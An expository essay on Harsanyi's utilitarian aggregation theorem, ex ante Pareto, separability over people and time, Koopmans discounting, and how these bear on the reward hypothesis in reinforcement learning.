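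| Option | Expected sum of utilities | Expected sum of square roots | Expected lower utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) for certain | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 in every row, so ex ante Pareto requires all three options to be equally good. Only the sum of utilities ranks them that way. Anyone who maximises an expected sum over people must treat the two gambles as equally good. The planner who adds square roots does so, but prefers a certain 0.5 for each person to either gamble.

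### For and against the premise

Harsanyi regarded ex ante Pareto as a form of individualism. If all that matters is how things go for individuals, it is hard to see how an option could be better for every one of them yet worse overall.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, give an example in which they think the option with the higher expected utility for each person is worse. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines. The first would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, at a utility of 0.8 each. The second would leave one child with full sight, at a utility of 1, and the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one with full sight, so the second medicine gives each an expected utility of 0.825 and is better by ex ante Pareto.

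Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would be lucky, she should choose the first medicine. The total would be lower, at 1.6 instead of 1.65, but the worse-off child would gain enough to justify the loss. Since this holds whichever child would be lucky, they conclude that she should choose it even without knowing. Their principle is that if we would rightly rank two options the same way in every state of the world, we should rank them that way before we know which state is actual.

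Teresa might want to tell each child that the second medicine was the best she could do for them, given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian who knew the result would have objected on behalf of one child. They don't extend this argument to a choice that affects only Adam, because Teresa would prefer the gamble if she knew he would win and the certain 0.8 if she knew he would lose, so their principle doesn't apply.

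I think their principle is hard to deny, but the argument also depends on a judgement about what Teresa should do if she knew who would win. A utilitarian would choose the higher total even then, and so has no reason to give up ex ante Pareto.

If Adam and Bill were adults who both wanted the gamble, refusing them might seem to disrespect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that autonomy covers only the choices people have a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. They accept that she may have good reason to follow Adam and Bill's wishes if the two men have appointed her as their agent.

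In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. But screening would have helped some of the women who would otherwise end up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that public officials have to consider how health is distributed, as well as each woman's expected benefit.

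Some violations of ex ante Pareto are harder to defend. The planner who adds square roots prefers a certain 0.45 for each person to an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0), because the expected sum of square roots is 1.34 for the certain option and 1 for the gamble. This choice lowers each person's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.45, even though the gamble would leave both people equally well off whatever its result. Gustafsson points out that a prioritarian of this kind can even lower everybody's expected utility while increasing inequality, both in people's chances and in the results.

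In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) looks for a ranking that avoids this problem. He values each distribution by the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and ranks lotteries by the expected value of that level. The planner who looks at the worse-off person already does this. A planner who uses square roots can do it by averaging the roots and squaring the result, which gives 0.25 for (1, 0). On this scale the options in the table score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The ranking departs from everyone's expected utility only when risk creates inequality. Fleurbaey acknowledges that this approach rarely lets us evaluate a choice for one group, such as people now alive, without information about everybody else.

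An egalitarian could instead keep ex ante Pareto and give up expected utility for the overall ranking, as Peter Diamond proposed. Fleurbaey objects with an example. Suppose two regions are both at level 5, and climate change will move one to 8 and the other to 2, with each region equally likely to be the one that gains. Each region's expected level is still 5, so someone who cares only about the distribution of expected levels thinks the change is harmless. But the same person thinks that (8, 2) and (2, 8) are both worse than (5, 5), and one of them is certain to happen.

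A third option is to count inequality as bad for the people who suffer it. Suppose being worse off than someone else lowers a person's welfare by 0.2. An even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) then gives each person an expected welfare of 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 each would get for certain from (0.5, 0.5), so ex ante Pareto favours the equal outcome. Fleurbaey attributes this approach to Broome and to Peter Hammond, and complains that nobody has worked out exactly how to measure the loss from inequality. Under this approach, the theorem still shows that W is a sum with one term for each person, but each person's term now depends on how well off other people are. W is therefore not an additive representation in terms of people's original levels of welfare.

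*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises the separate problem that the principle is not fully defined, because a person's chances can depend on how we pick that person out. With Teresa's second medicine, Adam has an even chance of full sight, but "the child who will end up worse off" is certain to get 0.65. If an option must be better for everyone however we pick them out, the second medicine doesn't qualify, so ex ante Pareto doesn't require Teresa to choose it.

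### Is the theorem a trick?

Schwarz accepts Debreu's argument that strong separability lets utility be written as a sum. But in *Harsanyi's trick* he argues that Harsanyi's argument looks convincing only because each assumption seems harmless on its own, and he applies the same proof to holidays.

Suppose we care only about a holiday's remoteness and duration, each on a scale from 0 to 1. We like (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, and prefer both to (0, 0). A travel agency sells holidays and lotteries between them. We value a lottery by its expected value, and define its remoteness and duration as the averages for the holidays it might give us, weighted by probability. If the value of everything the agency sells depends only on remoteness and duration, then, with a suitable unit and zero, the value of a holiday must be its remoteness plus its duration.

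This is absurd, because we might well want longer holidays when we travel further. Suppose a holiday's value is r + d + rd, where r is its remoteness and d its duration. The expected value is 1.5 for an even chance of (r, d) = (1, 1) or (0, 0), and 1 for an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both lotteries have an average remoteness and duration of 0.5, so their values can't depend on those averages alone. Schwarz thinks Harsanyi's assumptions rule out interaction between people in the same way.

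He is right about holidays, but people are different in two respects. First, a lottery can be better or worse for a person who faces it, whereas nobody has a reason to care about a lottery's average remoteness. One of Harsanyi's stated premises is that only how good a lottery is for each person matters to its overall value, and this is a substantive moral claim. Second, the scale for remoteness is arbitrary. We could measure it in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, and adding duration to each would give different rankings. But a person's own ranking of lotteries fixes their utility scale except for its unit and zero.

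A reader commented on Schwarz's post that any proof of a radical conclusion from plausible premises would count as a trick by his standard. That seems fair, but Schwarz makes the important point that no single premise rules out interaction between people. A planner who maximises the expected utility of the worse-off person allows interaction and satisfies every premise except ex ante Pareto. A planner who ranks lotteries by the lower of the two people's expected utilities also allows interaction and satisfies ex ante Pareto, but violates the independence axiom. An egalitarian whom Broome asks to name the premise they reject can therefore name either ex ante Pareto or independence.

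### What the sum adds up

The theorem also started a debate about its ethical meaning, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to maximise total welfare. Harsanyi's sum adds numbers that represent people's rankings of lotteries, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that these numbers need not measure welfare. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, he wrote that the theorem yields "only linearity".

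Suppose we can measure welfare independently, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. A certain 5 units of welfare is then better for a person than an even chance of 10 or 0, since its expected utility is 2.24 compared with 1.58. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum ranks welfare levels of (5, 5) above (10, 0), by 4.47 to 3.16, although total welfare is the same. So the overall ranking is prioritarian about welfare, yet it satisfies ex ante Pareto. (The planner in the table violated it by taking the square roots of people's utilities, which already included their caution about risk.)

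Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen, but think the theorem is significant because it links risk to inequality. If it is good for people to be cautious with their own welfare, the overall ranking must favour the worse off to a matching degree. If a gamble is exactly as good for someone as getting its average welfare for certain, the overall ranking must be utilitarian.

The economist John Weymark made the related objection that we don't have to represent a person's ranking by von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If we replaced each utility u with 2ᵘ, the sum would become a product, but the overall ranking would stay the same. Weymark concluded that we should attach no significance to the function's linearity. The overall ranking still has an additive representation, but we can't infer from the sum alone that it orders outcomes by total welfare.

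Broome's reply depends on what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. If the hypothesis is true, utility and welfare can differ only in unit and zero. Broome admits that it looks implausible at first, since it implies that keeping your current welfare is exactly as good for you as a coin toss that would either double it or reduce it to zero. But he suggests that we may have no prior notion of how much welfare a life contains. In that case we can use the hypothesis to define amounts of welfare.

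Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi similarly. She argues that the term "well-being" has been too imprecise to pick out one quantity. She compares it to "size" in the question of whether one box is twice the size of another, where "size" could mean side length, face area or volume. If she is right, Sen is asking Harsanyi to match a quantity that nobody has specified.

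However, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several ways to specify a measure of welfare without lotteries, including ranking changes from one life to another. If exchanging a bad life for a middling one is exactly as good as exchanging the middling one for a good one, the middling life is halfway between the other two in welfare. Someone who can make such comparisons without thinking about gambles has an independent measure of welfare, and can sensibly ask whether it matches people's utilities.

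Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen on his own terms. They imagine an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, measured independently. They assume that this observer could extend the ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that, under these assumptions and some technical conditions, each person's welfare must equal that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

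The square-root example shows why. The observer thinks welfare levels of (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good. If people's utilities are the square roots of their welfare, Harsanyi's theorem requires the observer to rank by a√w₁ + b√w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two people's welfare. For (10, 0) and (0, 10) to be equally good, a and b must be equal. But then (5, 5) scores 4.47a and (10, 0) scores 3.16a, so this observer cannot extend the ranking in the required way.

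Fleurbaey and Mongin infer that anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's welfare, though the weights could be unequal. They say this is a reply to Sen, not a justification of utilitarianism. The reply's strength depends on whether someone who maximises total welfare can accept Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin think such a person could reject them only by doubting the axioms or ex ante Pareto. But the example shows that a classical utilitarian must reject them if people should be cautious with their own welfare.

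### Weaker premises

Harsanyi assumed expected utility for everybody, but *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, by Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, derives a sum over people without assuming it for anyone. One premise is statewise dominance: a lottery is better overall if its outcome is better in every state of the world. Another premise implies that two lotteries are equally good if each person has the same chances in both.

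The Gini ranking shows how these conflict with interaction between people. It prefers (4, 4, 4) to (3, 6, 4), and (3, 6, 20) to (4, 4, 20). Now toss a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | (4, 4, 4) | (3, 6, 20) |
| Second lottery | (3, 6, 4) | (4, 4, 20) |

The first lottery has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, so it is better by dominance. But in both lotteries the first person has an even chance of 3 or 4, the second of 4 or 6, and the third of 4 or 20. Since each person has the same chances in both, the lotteries must also be equally good. Any ranking that violates strong separability leads to a contradiction like this one. With at least three people and some further conditions, Debreu's theorem then implies that the ranking can be represented by a sum over people. Gustafsson and colleagues also derive expected value across states. The terms of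 the sum can be any increasing functions of people's welfare, so the sum may be prioritarian.

They prove a second theorem for cases where the population can vary. Its main premise compares only the prospects of people who are certain to exist. Suppose Bob will exist whatever happens, but Ann will exist only if a fair coin lands heads. The first policy gives Bob a welfare level of 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and the second gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. If Ann exists, her level is 1 under either policy. The second policy gives Bob better prospects and doesn't affect Ann, so their premise counts it as better. Someone who maximises expected average welfare must prefer the first policy, because its expected average is 4 (1 on heads and 7 on tails), while the second policy's is 3 (5 on heads and 1 on tails).

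Unlike the premise about equal chances, this one allows an egalitarian to prefer an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) to an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each of the theorem's other premises also allows this preference, but together the premises require the two gambles to be equally good. Schwarz's complaint about premises that are harmless only in isolation applies better to this theorem than to Harsanyi's.

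McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, assume even less. They start with a single ranking of the chances a person might face, which applies to everybody. This ranking need not satisfy completeness, continuity or independence. They keep the premise about equal chances and add a form of impartiality. Giving one person 1 and the other 0 is then as good as tossing a coin to decide who gets 1. Since the coin toss gives each person an even chance of 1 or 0, it is also as good as an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0). In general, we can evaluate any lottery by asking how good it would be for someone to have an equal chance of being each person in it. Harsanyi proposed this test in 1953.

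This result no longer guarantees a sum. Suppose that when someone faces three equally likely levels of welfare, we weight the lowest by 5/9, the middle one by 3/9 and the highest by 1/9. The overall ranking of sure outcomes for three people is then the Gini ranking. The overall ranking avoids the contradiction above by giving up dominance, and it ranks the two lotteries in the table as equally good.

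McCarthy and colleagues show that the overall ranking can again be represented by a sum over people if the ranking of a person's prospects satisfies independence, although people's utilities may then be vectors instead of single numbers. Even leximin can be represented this way. Each person's utility is a list that marks their welfare level, and adding the lists gives the number of people at each level. We then compare these totals from the lowest level upwards.

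A planner might also satisfy ex ante Pareto only approximately. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, assumes that whenever everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the first lottery's overall utility is at most some amount ε below the second's. He proves that overall utility is then always within ε/2 of a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

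This bound is exact for a planner who maximises the expected utility of the worse-off person. With two people whose utilities run from 0 to 1, that planner's largest violation is 0.5, the difference between the values the planner assigns to a certain (0.5, 0.5) and to an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). The lower of the two utilities is always within 0.25 of (u₁ + u₂)/2 − 0.25. An error of 0.25 is large, because the planner's scale also runs from 0 to 1. The result therefore guarantees a nearly utilitarian planner only if the violations are small compared with the range of outcomes.

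*Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025) derives an unweighted sum of welfare from weak conditions of anonymity and dominance, in a way meant to avoid the main ethical objections to earlier derivations. But the derivation assumes that a person's lifetime welfare is the integral of their utility at each moment, so its sum over people depends on a sum over times.

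## Taking turns and the sum over time

Harsanyi's theorem gives each person one term in the sum, but it doesn't say how the good and bad days of a life combine to produce that term. Suppose Ann and Bob have one unit of some good to allocate on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each unit must go to one of them. They could take turns, or the same person could have both units. We can evaluate the two patterns by three rules:

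- Add up the square roots of the two people's totals.
- Give each day the two-person Gini value, with a weight of 3 for whoever has less that day and 1 for whoever has more, and add up the days.
- Take the square root of what each person has on each day, and add up all four numbers.

| Rule | Taking turns | One person has both | The rule is a sum over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots of totals | 2 | 1.41 | people |
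| Gini value of each day | 2 | 2 | days |
| Square roots of daily amounts | 2 | 2 | people and days |

Only the first rule favours taking turns. No sum over days can represent its ranking, because the best use of Tuesday's unit depends on who had Monday's. If Ann had Monday's unit, Bob should get Tuesday's, and vice versa. In a sum over days, Monday's term is the same whoever gets Tuesday's unit, so it cancels, and Tuesday's unit should go to the same person whoever had Monday's.

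The second rule is not a sum over people. Suppose Ann and Bob each get one unit during the two days, and Bob gets his on Monday. If Ann also gets hers on Monday, the days are worth 4 and 0. If she gets it on Tuesday, they are worth 1 and 1. So the better day for Ann's unit is whichever day Bob gets his. In a sum over people, Bob's term would cancel when we compare Ann's two options, so his day would not affect which one is better.

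*Non-Egalitarianism* (Huemer 2003) objects to this kind of rule with an example. One person has an unpleasant dental appointment at 10:30 and another has one at 11:00. If we measure inequality moment by moment, the second person has a reason to move to 10:30 so that both suffer at once. Huemer finds this arbitrary and thinks an egalitarian should compare complete lives instead.

Comparing complete lives can also give awkward results. *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani 2017) gives an example in which lives have four stages. Half the people have welfare levels of (10, 10, 0, 0) and the other half have (0, 0, 10, 10). Everybody's total is 20, so someone who compares only totals finds no inequality, just as if everyone had (5, 5, 5, 5). The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objected that this would excuse any inequality, however severe, as long as people later changed places. But a measure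 that compares people stage by stage can rate changing places no better than an arrangement in which half the people have 10 at every stage and the rest have 0.

### Snapshots

Broome, in *The value of living longer*, calls an assessment of everybody's wellbeing at one time a "snapshot" valuation. People rely on snapshots when they say that a country's health has improved since last year. To evaluate a whole history this way, we value each time separately and then combine the values:

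G = F(v₁, v₂, …, v_T).

Here G is the value of the history, each vₜ depends only on people's wellbeing at time t, and F increases with each vₜ. G can be written this way only if times are separable. We must be able to value what happens at one time without knowing what happens at others, and the snapshot values vₜ must together determine G. Broome requires only weak separability, so F need not be a sum.

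In the turn-taking example, one person has a unit and the other has nothing on each day, whether they take turns or one person gets everything. If it doesn't matter which person is which, each day's snapshot has the same value under both patterns, so taking turns is exactly as good as giving one person everything, whatever F is.

The alternative is to value each person's life first and then combine the lives, as the first rule does. This requires separability of lives, which Broome finds plausible because he thinks overall value depends only on how well off each individual is. He rejects separability of times because of its implications for longevity. Suppose two countries each have exactly two people alive at every moment, all at the same constant level of wellbeing, but people in the first country live twice as long. Separability of times implies that the two histories are equally good,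 since the countries are equally well off at every moment, but Broome thinks the first is better.

Someone could deny that it is better, a position Broome calls "separatism". The simplest version adds up everyone's wellbeing at every time. On this view, if a person dies and somebody new has the same wellbeing in their place, nothing of value is lost. Broome rejects separatism as implausible, but he accepts that arguments about personal identity might support it.

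Huemer uses a sum over times to argue against egalitarianism itself. He compares three worlds, each with two people whose lives have two halves:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 75, then 75 | 75, then 75 |
| World 2 | 100, then 50 | 50, then 100 |
| World 3 | 100, then 100 | 50, then 50 |

Worlds 1 and 2 give everyone the same lifetime total, and Huemer thinks that how evenly a person's wellbeing is spread over their life doesn't matter, so these worlds are equally good. In both world 2 and world 3, each half has one person at 100 and one at 50. If a world's value is the sum of the values of its halves, worlds 2 and 3 are equally good, so world 3 is as good as world 1, despite its inequality.

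Huemer expects egalitarians to reject the sum over halves, and argues that this leads them to make strange choices. Suppose we raise the second person in world 3 from 50 to 60 in the second half, and an egalitarian still thinks the result is worse than world 2. After the first half, with the first person at 100 and the second at 50, we can choose levels of (100, 60) or (50, 100) for the second half. Taken alone, (100, 60) is better because it has a higher total and a smaller gap. Huemer infers that the egalitarian should choose it, even though it leads to the world the egalitarian thinks is worse.

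But this inference assumes that we should judge the second half in isolation. Someone who rejects separability of times can choose whichever second half makes the whole history better, just as Ann and Bob can give Tuesday's unit to whoever missed out on Monday, provided they remember who that was. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness in a series of decisions often depends on the history, and *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) adds that keeping a perfect record can require too much computation.

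### Separable over people and times

We can put everybody's wellbeing in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each day. If lives are separable, each row has its own ranking that doesn't depend on the other rows, but the value of one day in a person's life can still depend on that person's other days. If times are separable, each column has its own ranking that doesn't depend on the other columns, but one person's contribution can still depend on how other people fare that day. If both hold, neither kind of dependence is possible, and the value of the grid is a sum with one term for each person on each day.

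Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, prove this for any grid with at least two rows and two columns. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and raising the number in any cell must always be an improvement. The set of possible grids must also meet certain conditions, which hold if each cell can take any value in some open interval, whatever the other cells contain.

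The proof uses a result by the economist W. M. Gorman on overlapping separable groups. Ann's row and Monday's column share one cell, Ann's Monday. Gorman showed that if every cell matters, the shared cell is also separable, and so are the cells in only one of the groups and the cells of both groups combined. Applying this repeatedly shows that every group of cells is separable. By Debreu's theorem, utility can then be written as a sum over the cells.

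No such sum can consistently favour taking turns. Write AB for the history in which Ann has Monday's unit and Bob has Tuesday's, and so on. In each cell, a person has one unit in exactly one of AB and BA, and in exactly one of AA and BB. The two pairs therefore contain the same terms:

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

So AB and BA can't both be better than both AA and BB. If swapping Ann and Bob throughout also makes no difference, then V(AB) = V(BA) and V(AA) = V(BB), and all four histories are equally good. This is true even if later days count for less or the terms are concave, as in the third rule. Concave terms give priority to people who are badly off on a given day, but they don't take into account who was badly off on earlier days.

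Mongin and Pivato point out that one can read their theorem either as a derivation of the sum or as a reason to reject one of the theorem's premises. Someone who thinks Ann and Bob should take turns, whoever goes first, has to reject separability of lives or separability of times. The first rule violates only separability of times, so it is the natural choice for a prioritarian who cares about how whole lives go.

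The columns could also stand for states of nature. Mongin and Pivato assume that the ranking of distributions is the same in every state, and derive a weighted sum over people and expected utility across states. This is a form of Harsanyi's theorem that doesn't assume expected utility for anyone.

### From one day to a lifetime

The same questions arise within one life. In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a formula, now called discounted utility, for the value of consuming c₁ in the first period, c₂ in the second and so on:

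u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …

If δ is ½, a unit of utility tomorrow counts half as much as a unit today, and a unit the day after counts a quarter as much. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports that Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans made the formula look less arbitrary by deriving it from conditions on preferences. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a simplified version with two main conditions. The first is that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what happens later. The second, stationarity, is that if two streams have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change how the streams are ranked.

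By stationarity, what holds for the first two periods also holds for the second and third, the third and fourth, and so on. These pairs overlap, so Gorman's result makes every group of periods separable, and (for streams that vary over finitely many periods) Debreu's theorem gives a sum:

v₁(c₁) + v₂(c₂) + v₃(c₃) + …

The ranking of streams that share the same first period depends on v₂(c₂) + v₃(c₃) + …. If we delete that period and move the rest one period earlier, the ranking depends on v₁(c₂) + v₂(c₃) + …, and stationarity requires the two rankings to agree. Since the sum is unique up to the choice of unit and zero, v₂ must equal δv₁ plus a constant, for some positive number δ. For the same reason, v₃ equals δv₂ plus a constant, and so on. If we write u for v₁ and drop the constants, we get Samuelson's formula.

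For an endless future, δ must be below 1, because otherwise a stream with the same positive utility in every period would have an infinite total. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, could therefore derive impatience from conditions that don't mention it. Over a finite life, δ can be 1 or more, so Mongin and Pivato add impatience as a separate condition in their finite version. Bleichrodt and colleagues correct a flaw in Koopmans's analysis, which had unintentionally required u to be bounded.

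When the periods are generations, discounting becomes an ethical matter. Fonseca notes in *The Koopmans Axiomatization* that without discounting, we could justify destroying one generation to give every later one a tiny gain, because the gains would go on forever. But discounting could also justify environmental damage whose effects come only in the distant future.

Stationarity is a further condition that a sum over times need not meet. *Separability* describes someone who prefers £100 now to £105 tomorrow, but £105 in eleven days to £100 in ten. A sum can represent these preferences if a pound today counts for 1 and a pound on any later day counts for 0.9. The first comparison is then 100 to 94.5, and the second is 94.5 to 90. Ten days later, if the person still gives extra weight to whichever day is "today", they will prefer the £100. Their preferences are then inconsistent over time,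 even though they are additive at each moment.

Koopmans's conditions concern streams that are certain. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, extends Harsanyi's reasoning to lotteries over a single life, with times in place of people. If two lotteries that are equally good at each time must also be equally good for the whole life, the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of the life is a sum over times. The person who would hate two lean years in a row rejects this premise. They would rather toss a coin to decide which year is lean than to decide whether both are, although each year has an even chance of being lean either way.

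### Wine, habits and improving sequences

Many people like wine now and then but not every evening. We can represent such a person by adding 1 for each evening with wine and subtracting 2 each time they have it two evenings running. If there will be no wine tomorrow, a glass tonight adds 1 after an evening without wine and subtracts 1 after an evening with it. The value of tonight's glass depends on yesterday, so the ranking is not separable. It isn't stationary either, because wine followed by a dry evening is better than two dry evenings, but the order reverses if we add an evening with wine before each pair.

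This person can still rank lotteries by the expected score and satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The score is even a sum, but some of its terms depend on pairs of evenings. Samuelson also used wine as an example in 1952, observing that the wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow could affect how he traded off wine against milk today. Frederick and colleagues also quote Koopmans as admitting that there is "no clear reason" why goods in different periods shouldn't complement each other.

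George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people to plan five Saturday dinners. When the only special meal was at a French restaurant, 89 per cent preferred it on the third weekend and 11 per cent on the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, 51 per cent chose the third weekend for the French meal and 49 per cent the first. Separability requires the shared lobster dinner to make no difference, but at least 38 per cent of the respondents must have switched. They may have wanted to spread out their treats. Frederick and colleagues add that people who make such choices don't regard them as mistakes, even when someone points out the pattern, and probably aren't mistaken.

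Habits create a similar dependence, since a cup of coffee may matter more to someone who has been drinking a lot of coffee. Economists often represent this by writing the utility of a period as u(cₜ; zₜ), where the habit zₜ is a weighted sum of past consumption, such as γcₜ₋₁ + γ²cₜ₋₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The utility of a life is still a sum of one term per period, but each term depends on earlier periods through zₜ, so the sum is not an additive representation in terms of consumption.

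People also like things to get better. In one study, most preferred wages that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over wages that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. They did so even after the researchers explained that they could spend more every year by taking the falling wages and saving some of the early pay. In another study, 82 to 92 per cent preferred a headache that gradually eased to one that gradually worsened, though the total pain was the same.

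These preferences conflict with the usual version of discounted utility, but not necessarily with separability. With δ above 1, later periods count for more, and the formula ranks 1, 2, 3 above 3, 2, 1. But when people choose when to receive a single reward, they usually want it sooner, which requires δ to be below 1, so no single value of δ fits both kinds of choice.

### Are the attributes to blame?

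A defender of separability can reply, along the lines of *Separability*, that our descriptions of these lives leave out something the person wants. The wine drinker may care about enjoyment, and may enjoy a second evening of wine less. If we describe each evening by how much they enjoy it instead of what they drink, a sum over evenings could represent their ranking.

This is a good reply about wine and coffee, and Broome draws the same distinction between consumption and wellbeing. He thinks separability of consumption over time is obviously false, since the benefit of a tetanus injection depends on when you last had one. But this doesn't show that separability of wellbeing is false, because the earlier injection changes how much good the later one does.

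The reply works less well if the person wants something that doesn't happen at any particular time. If someone likes steady pleasure, we can add a term for steadiness to the sum, but that term depends on the whole stream of pleasure rather than on any single day.

We could still write the first rule for Ann and Bob as a sum over days. Monday's unit contributes 1. Tuesday's contributes another 1 if it goes to the person who missed out on Monday, but only √2 − 1, or about 0.41, if it goes to the same person again. The totals are 2 and about 1.41, as before. But Tuesday's term depends on who got Monday's unit, so we have only moved the interaction between the days into the description of Tuesday. We could write any scalar representation as a sum over days in this way, by including the entire past in the description of the last day and assigning the whole value to that day.

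Broome calls dividing up a value in this way "dispersing" it, and he therefore insists that anyone who does so must show that each share belongs where they put it. Otherwise we would need to know the total before we could divide it, and adding up the shares would not help us find it.

He tests the idea on longevity by counting a person's lifespan as part of their wellbeing at every moment. Suppose two countries each have two people alive at any moment. In the first, everyone lives for two years. In the second, one of the two has a one-year life and the other has a three-year life. The lifespans in every snapshot of either country add up to four years, so comparing snapshots still doesn't favour either country. But over six years, the twelve years of living are shared among six people in the first country and eight in the second, where the average life is therefore shorter. Dispersal fails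 here because people who live longer appear in more snapshots, which gives their lifespans too much weight.

Cullity (2005), reviewing Broome's *Weighing Lives*, raises a related doubt about a single life. Broome proposes, as a default theory, that lifetime wellbeing is the sum of wellbeing at each time. Cullity thinks Nelson Mandela's life went better for him because he triumphed over adversity, although he was badly off while in prison on Robben Island. Broome could say that Mandela's later success made those years better for him at the time, since completing a project can make the earlier work on it good for a person. Cullity finds this hard to accept about the years in prison. He also worries that it reverses the order of explanation, because we would be using the value of the whole life to decide how good each year was.

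## Reward in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually assume a sum over time, whereas Koopmans derived one from conditions on preferences. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A robot vacuum cleaner might receive 1 for each patch of dirt it picks up and −10 for falling down the stairs. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes its expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. Most algorithms require a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

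Computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). It combines the claim that one number can measure how well a whole history serves the goal with the claim that this number is a sum of rewards for individual steps. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough for the first claim, but the second needs further assumptions.

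### Reward as a change in utility

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories. If the ranking satisfies the four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). We can then define the reward for a step t as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Suppose the utilities after zero, one, two and three steps are 0, 4, 3 and 9. If each reward is the change in utility, the rewards are 4, −1 and 6, which add up to 9. The rewards always add up to the last utility minus the first, because the utilities in between cancel.

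So Sutton's hypothesis is trivially true of any goal that satisfies the four axioms, provided the reward may depend on the entire history. We did the same thing for Ann and Bob when we let the value of Tuesday's unit depend on who had Monday's. We learn nothing about the goal from this sum, and it is hard to use because an agent would generally need a complete memory of the past to work out its reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited resources may be unable to do so.

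Some goals don't require memory. A chess player cares about the final position, not how the game reached it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if only the starting and final states matter, a path's utility is φ(final state) − φ(starting state) for some function φ. The reward for a step is then the change in φ, which depends only on the states just before and after the step. They contrast such goals with figure skating, where judges care about the whole performance.

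A reward of this kind has to count losses as well as gains. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also aims to beat the previous day's time. Unless she penalizes herself for getting slower, her best strategy is to slow down and speed up again indefinitely.

### Ignoring the past

To get a Markov reward for goals that concern more than the final state, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom called memorylessness. If two pasts lead to the same state, the agent must rank lotteries over what happens next in the same way after both. They prove that a ranking satisfies this axiom and the original four if and only if it has a utility function of the form

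u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on the utility of everything that comes later.

The proof relies on the fact that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique except for its unit and zero. By memorylessness, putting the step t before every possible future doesn't change the ranking of those futures. The utilities with and without t therefore represent the same ranking, so we can convert one scale into the other by multiplying by a positive number, m(t), and adding a constant, r(t).

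Suppose an investor starts with $1 and wants to maximise expected final wealth. A year in which wealth grows by a factor of x has a reward of x − 1 and a multiplier of x. Two years of fourfold growth have a utility of 3 + 4 × 3 = 15, which is the investor's profit when $1 becomes $16, while the two rewards alone add up to only 6. Yet the investor can forget how earlier years went, because they don't affect which gamble is best now.

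Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh remove the multipliers with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose two lotteries each continue from the same past with probability p. Replacing that past in both with another that leads to the same state must not change the ranking of the lotteries, whatever happens with the remaining probability.

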